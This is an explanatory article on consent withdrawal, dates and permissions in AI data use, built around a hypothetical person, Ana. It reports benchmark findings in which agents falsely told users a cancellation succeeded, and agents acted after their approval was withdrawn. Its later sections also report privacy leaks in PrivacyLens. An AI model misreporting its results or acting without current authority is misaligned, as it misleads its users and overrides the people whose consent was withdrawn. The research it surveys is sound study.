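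Partial information about a date is often enough to decide whether a rule applies. If the developer knew only that Ana was born in 2006, it could be sure that she was a child throughout 2023 and an adult throughout 2025. Only 2024 would be uncertain, and the safe assumption for that year depends on the rule. If the rule protects children, the developer should treat her as a child until the end of 2024. If the rule gives her a right at eighteen, the developer should accept her request to use it from the start of 2024.

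Keeping this record reduces privacy. To check one permission, the developer now stores Ana's date of birth, her parent's identity, both of her names and a history of her decisions. A method that never deletes an entry conflicts with her right to erasure.

The developer can reduce the conflict by keeping only what it still needs. After erasing the recordings, it could replace the table with a code that identifies the files and a note that it has not been allowed to use them since 1 March 2026. It could then no longer prove that it had consent for the January training. If it keeps evidence for legal claims, it should store that evidence separately, with its own deletion date, so that staff who only need to know whether they may use a file never see Ana's history. They don't need her date of birth either, since "adult since 2024" is enough.

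Finding the missing birth dates of strangers in scraped photographs could do more harm than not having them, because it would probably require face recognition. Excluding every picture that seems to show a child would misjudge some ages, but the developer wouldn't have to identify anyone.

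## Do AI models and agents notice that a permission has ended?

A program can determine Ana's permission from dated rows, but an AI assistant usually has to rely on emails and old conversations. Suppose the developer's staff ask a chatbot on 15 April 2026 whether they may train on her recordings. To answer correctly, it must know the current date, identify Ana's present status (an adult who has withdrawn consent) and find the rule that fits both. Researchers have tested these abilities separately.

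No published test appears to measure directly whether a model notices that someone has withdrawn consent to the use of their data. The closest tests measure whether assistants drop outdated facts about their users and whether agents stop when someone withdraws approval.

### Today's date

A language model has no clock, so its estimate of the current date comes from its training text unless the surrounding software supplies the date. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) asked models for the current year and also had them continue sentences that began with words such as "In 1960 there". A model that continues with "was" treats the year as past, while one that continues with "is" or "will" treats it as present or future.

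In 13 models without instruction training, the year implied by the verbs differed from the end of the training data by an average of 0.85 years. Other models were then given a different year in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. One small model, trained with such prompts, stated the new year correctly for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its verb tenses matched the new year for only 1.7%. The best of the larger models stated every year correctly, and its verb tenses matched for 53.3%.

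Choosing a verb tense is much simpler than legal reasoning, and these models are far smaller than the leading chatbots. But the results show that a model can state the right date without using it consistently. A model whose training data ended in 2023 might state that it is 2026 and still write about Ana's eighteenth birthday in 2024 as a future event. Ordinary software compares dates reliably, so it should compare them and give the model the result.

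### The person's present status

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether assistants notice that a remembered fact no longer holds when nobody says so. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and months later mentions a broken leg. The test has 400 such pairs of remarks, most of them buried in long conversation histories, and three kinds of question about each:

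- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work
- an ordinary request, such as a plan for this week's commute
- a request with a false premise, such as a bicycle maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day"

The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% correctly overall. Its results depended heavily on the question and on how the two remarks were related:

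| Question | Both remarks concern the same fact | A change in one fact undermines another |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 92% | 69% |
| Ordinary request | 71% | 55% |
| False premise | 30% | 14% |

The false-premise result is the most worrying for consent, because staff who want an advertisement rarely ask whether a permission still exists. They are more likely to write, "Since we have Ana's consent, draft the next script."

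Separate memory systems, which store notes and search them later, mostly did worse. The best existing one, LightMem, found the new information for 77.5% of the direct and false-premise questions. But when new information arrived and the system recalled the matching old note, it marked the old note for updating only 3.3% of the time. The assistant then had both notes and nothing to show which was current.

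Chao and colleagues built a prototype that checks whether each related note is still valid when new information arrives. It raised the overall score of GPT-4o-mini, an older model, from 8.7% to 68.0%. With the prototype, GPT-4o-mini still scored only 32% and 43% on ordinary requests, below Gemini 3.1 Pro. Marking a note as outdated therefore doesn't guarantee that the assistant will act on the change.

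Ana's withdrawal should be easier to handle, because she says outright that her consent has ended. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, tested explicit updates and deletions in simulated conversations that lasted a week, a month or a quarter. Their score penalises answers that use obsolete facts:

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − F))

P is the share of required current facts that the answer includes, F is the share of obsolete facts that it leaves out, and λ is the share of all checks that concern obsolete facts. Suppose an answer should include three current facts and leave out one obsolete fact, but includes all four. P is 1, F is 0 and λ is 0.25, so the score is 0.75. That may be fair for a film recommendation, but it is too high for a permission, because an advertisement with three correct facts is still unlawful if it uses a voice that the company is not allowed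 to use.

The memory systems' average penalty grew from 18.2 points over a week to 29.5 over a quarter, on a combined scale of 300. The penalty shrank for models that read the conversations directly, but only because the older conversations no longer fitted into their input. Outdated memories also caused 16 of the 25 wrong recommendations the team examined by hand. An assistant's memory should therefore mark Ana's old consent as ended when she withdraws it, instead of storing her withdrawal as another note.

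### The rule for that date

In 2021, China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes, which still govern many disputes about earlier events. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, built a test from 51,956 civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024. A model reads the facts and the claims, then must name the applicable provisions and the version of each.

All nine models scored above 70% on samples of cases under the new law and below 25% on cases under the old law. Between 69% and 94% of their weighted errors came from applying the Civil Code where an older statute governed. Yet when asked about the law in isolation, the same models identified which version a provision came from at least 88% of the time and scored above 80% on questions about when each law applies.

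More reasoning effort rarely helped, but a hint about the law's effect over time often did. A weak hint raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's old-law score from about 14% to about 50%, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 2% to between 10% and 13%. The models mostly had the relevant knowledge but did not use it. If the pending changes to the GDPR take effect, a model with this bias would tend to judge the January 2026 training by the new text.

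Models also get the rules themselves wrong. In *norregel*, Nicolaysen (2026) asked models for amounts, percentages and age limits in Norwegian law on stated dates, without letting them look anything up. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the right value for 46.7% of 880 questions and an outdated one for 6.5%. Another 408 answers were also wrong, and 359 of these gave values that appeared nowhere in the provision's recorded history. Checking only for outdated answers would therefore miss most of the model's mistakes.

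Giving a model the text of the law avoids the memory problem if the text is the right version. In a Thai case from 2014, a woman claimed a social security payment after her sister died. The court refused because the 1999 version of the law didn't include siblings. The law has included them since 2015, so when a model was given today's version, its output was that she should receive the money.

*NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) measured this effect on 13 models with public weights, using 1,670 questions from Thai court decisions. When models read the current text instead of the text in force at the time of the decision, they scored an average of 0.25 points lower on a ten-point scale if the law had since changed, and 0.79 lower if it had been repealed. Amendments that changed only the wording did not lower scores. The average drops are small partly because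 the models often applied even the right text badly, and none scored above 5.8 with it. In a case like the sister's, however, using the wrong version reverses the answer.

Akarajaradwong and colleagues also checked 53 legal benchmarks and found none that graded whether a model used the right version of the law. A high score on those benchmarks is therefore poor evidence that a model can tell which version applies.

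In one setup, before the model searched the law, software removed every version of a statute that was not in force on the date of the decision. This works when the decision date determines which law applies. In many of the Chinese cases, the date of the underlying events determined that instead, so the filter would have supplied the wrong law. Someone has to choose which date to use before a date filter can help.

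### Whether sharing fits the setting

Some tests measure whether an assistant shares personal information appropriately. Many rely on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy. On this view, privacy means that information moves in ways that fit the setting it came from, not that it stays secret. Sharing a patient's diagnosis with a specialist can be appropriate, but sending it to the patient's employer violates the norms of medicine.

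Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms under which it is shared. Consent is one of those terms. When Ana withdraws her consent, only the terms change, while the developer, the audiobook company and the recordings stay the same. An assistant that judges a transfer by who is involved and what they are sharing would not be able to tell a transfer in February from one in March.

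In PrivacyLens, a 2024 test based on this account, Yijia Shao and colleagues had assistants write messages for users whose files contained sensitive information. GPT-4 leaked some of it in about a quarter of cases, even when instructed to protect privacy. Models did better when asked directly whether sharing would be acceptable, much as the models in *STALE* did better on direct questions. But PrivacyLens used fixed norms, so it can't show whether an assistant notices when sharing that was once acceptable no longer is.

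### Valid tokens for finished tasks

An agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as email or a company's database, to carry out a task over hours, days or weeks. To show that it may use a tool, it usually presents an access token, a piece of data that works like a temporary key. The service that provides the tool checks that the token is genuine, unexpired and valid for this type of request, but it usually has no information about why somebody issued the token.

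Suppose an audiobook company gives an agent a one-week token on Monday to fetch Ana's recordings for one book. The agent finishes on Tuesday, but the token still works on Friday, and the agent could use it to fetch them for an advertisement that nobody approved. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the difference between holding a valid token and having authority for a specific request.

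Their review proposes deciding permission each time an agent uses a tool, much as usage control does. Each decision should take into account the chain of people and agents behind the request, the operation, its target, the scope of the task and the "temporal/session context". A token's expiry date is then only an outer limit, because the task's own time conditions must also hold when the agent acts. The person who delegated the task must also be able to intervene while it is running. Such a system would refuse Friday's request because the task had ended, even though the token was still valid.

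Events can end a permission too. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a record of one agent's consent to the terms of another agent's service. The consent can last until a set date, a new version of the terms, a change in the service's capabilities, or any change. The design has a "Stale" state, separate from "Rejected", so a lapsed consent doesn't look like a refusal. Each clause keeps its identifier unless its meaning changes, so the agent can find the clauses that need a new decision. If the agent disputes one clause, it loses only the functions that clause governs.

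This is consent to a service's terms, not to the use of Ana's voice, and the named events concern the service. A version for people like Ana would need other triggers, such as a new purpose, a new recipient or her eighteenth birthday. It should also have an end date, in case nobody records one of these events.

### A withdrawal that stops halfway

Suppose the audiobook company's agent delegates narration to a second agent and distribution to a third. Surapani and colleagues note that sub-agents like these can have their own memories and credentials. When Ana withdraws her permission on 1 March, the company may stop the first agent while the second keeps working from a saved copy of the recordings.

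The company may not be able to see this happening. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia in March 2026, notes that a supervisor may see only the final output, that another organisation may control the logs, and that agents may act faster than a person can review their actions.

The first agent could notify the others, but it would have to know about every agent further down the chain. Short-lived tokens would stop the ones it missed, but only when the tokens expired. If every agent had to check one shared record before each use, the withdrawal would take effect as soon as someone entered it. But if that record failed, everyone's work would stop, and more companies would learn about Ana's decisions. The best arrangement is a shared record that returns only yes or no, with short-lived tokens as a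 backup. Neither would recall an audiobook that the third agent had already delivered.

### How often should an agent ask?

In *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), the user sees the exact action and its consequences before confirming, and the confirmation permits that action only once. If the action or its consequences change, the user must confirm again. This gives good protection for a payment or a publication, but having to confirm every file an agent opened would soon cause consent fatigue.

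The opposite approach is to grant a lasting permission early on. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) examines how an agent can later reuse that permission for something the user didn't intend, such as sending a message when the user expected a draft. The permission hasn't expired, but the user's reason for granting it no longer applies to what the agent is doing.

Kadaboina built a system that made people accept each new version of a company's terms before they could continue. The median time on the acceptance screen was under four seconds.

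Letting the agent decide when to ask doesn't help much either. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) compared different instructions on two fairly small models. Telling them to ask when unsure raised their scores by three and four points, which could have been chance, while telling them not to bother the user lowered each score by about four points. The instructions changed the number of questions by at most 0.3 per task. Designers should therefore build rules for when to ask into the software. An agent should ask when the purpose, the recipient or the consequences change, and before anything it can't undo, but not before each routine repetition.

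Asking the user again doesn't help if the consent belongs to someone else. A manager at the audiobook company can approve an advertisement but can't renew consent for Ana, so the agent has to check Ana's decision separately.

Ana might also use her own agent to withdraw. In *SovereignPA-Bench*, agents tried to cancel subscriptions while the company put up obstacles, such as an exit survey or an offer to pause. The agents failed to cancel in 440 attempts, and in 184 of those they told the user they had succeeded. More than half of these false reports came from one very small model, so a leading model would probably do better. Ana should still ask the company for confirmation.

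### Should the model decide, or an outside record?

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reports the closest existing test to a withdrawal of consent. Agents carried out 18 tasks with instructions that allowed them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. The agent received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool to check the current status.

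The table shows how many runs ended with the agent completing the task without authority. Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter blocked some of them.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
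| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The first column partly reflects missing information, because the agents had no way to discover a silent withdrawal. But their tools could reveal 14 of the other changes, and most models still completed more than half of those tasks without authority. The stronger models nearly always obeyed a notice. The status tool helped mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs, compared with 12 for Sonnet 5.5.

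An outside record is therefore of little use if the agent can choose not to consult it. In Santos-Grueiro's protected version, the service checks the approval in the same step that carries out the action, so the agent can't skip the check and nothing can change between the check and the action. This version allowed no unauthorised changes in the test, as its design guarantees. In a separate speed test, it added less than a millisecond on average to requests that took about 50 milliseconds, so speed is a poor reason to leave it out.

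A compulsory check can still give the wrong answer if the record is out of date, as the developer's was on 5 March, or if the designers forgot to include a condition.

A careless program can combine valid facts into a permission that nobody gave. Suppose Ana approves the first draft of a script, then approves the second draft and later withdraws that second approval. The program checks whether any approval is active and finds the one for the first draft. It then checks whether she ever approved the current draft and finds the withdrawn approval. Both checks pass, but no active approval covers the second draft. Santos-Grueiro avoids this by requiring one complete approval that meets every condition.

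Another gap appears when one company keeps the approvals and another carries out the action. In Santos-Grueiro's design, the first company issues a single-use pass with an expiry time. If Ana withdraws her approval after that, the pass may still work until it expires. A gap of a few seconds is tolerable for an advertisement that the company can take down, but a pass that lasts a week could be used days after she withdrew.

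The model makes different mistakes, such as not checking for a change, accepting a false premise, or applying the wrong version of a rule. However, it can read the email in which Ana withdraws her consent, while a database doesn't show the withdrawal until someone enters it. The safest arrangement is to let either the model or the record stop an action, but let only the record permit one. A model that finds Ana's unread email on 5 March could then halt the advertisement and alert a person, but a model that wrongly treats her consent as current could not override a withdrawal in the record.

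False alarms would delay some lawful work, and an agent also needs instructions for what to do after a refusal. In another of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, coding agents lost permission to publish to a live system but were not told. With no approval check, the three strongest models published to it in all 12 runs. When the check blocked them, they published to a test system in 11 of 12 runs, a fallback their instructions permitted. An audiobook agent told only to finish the book might look for a voice that sounds like Ana's, so it should have a similar fallback, such as another narrator who has agreed to the work.
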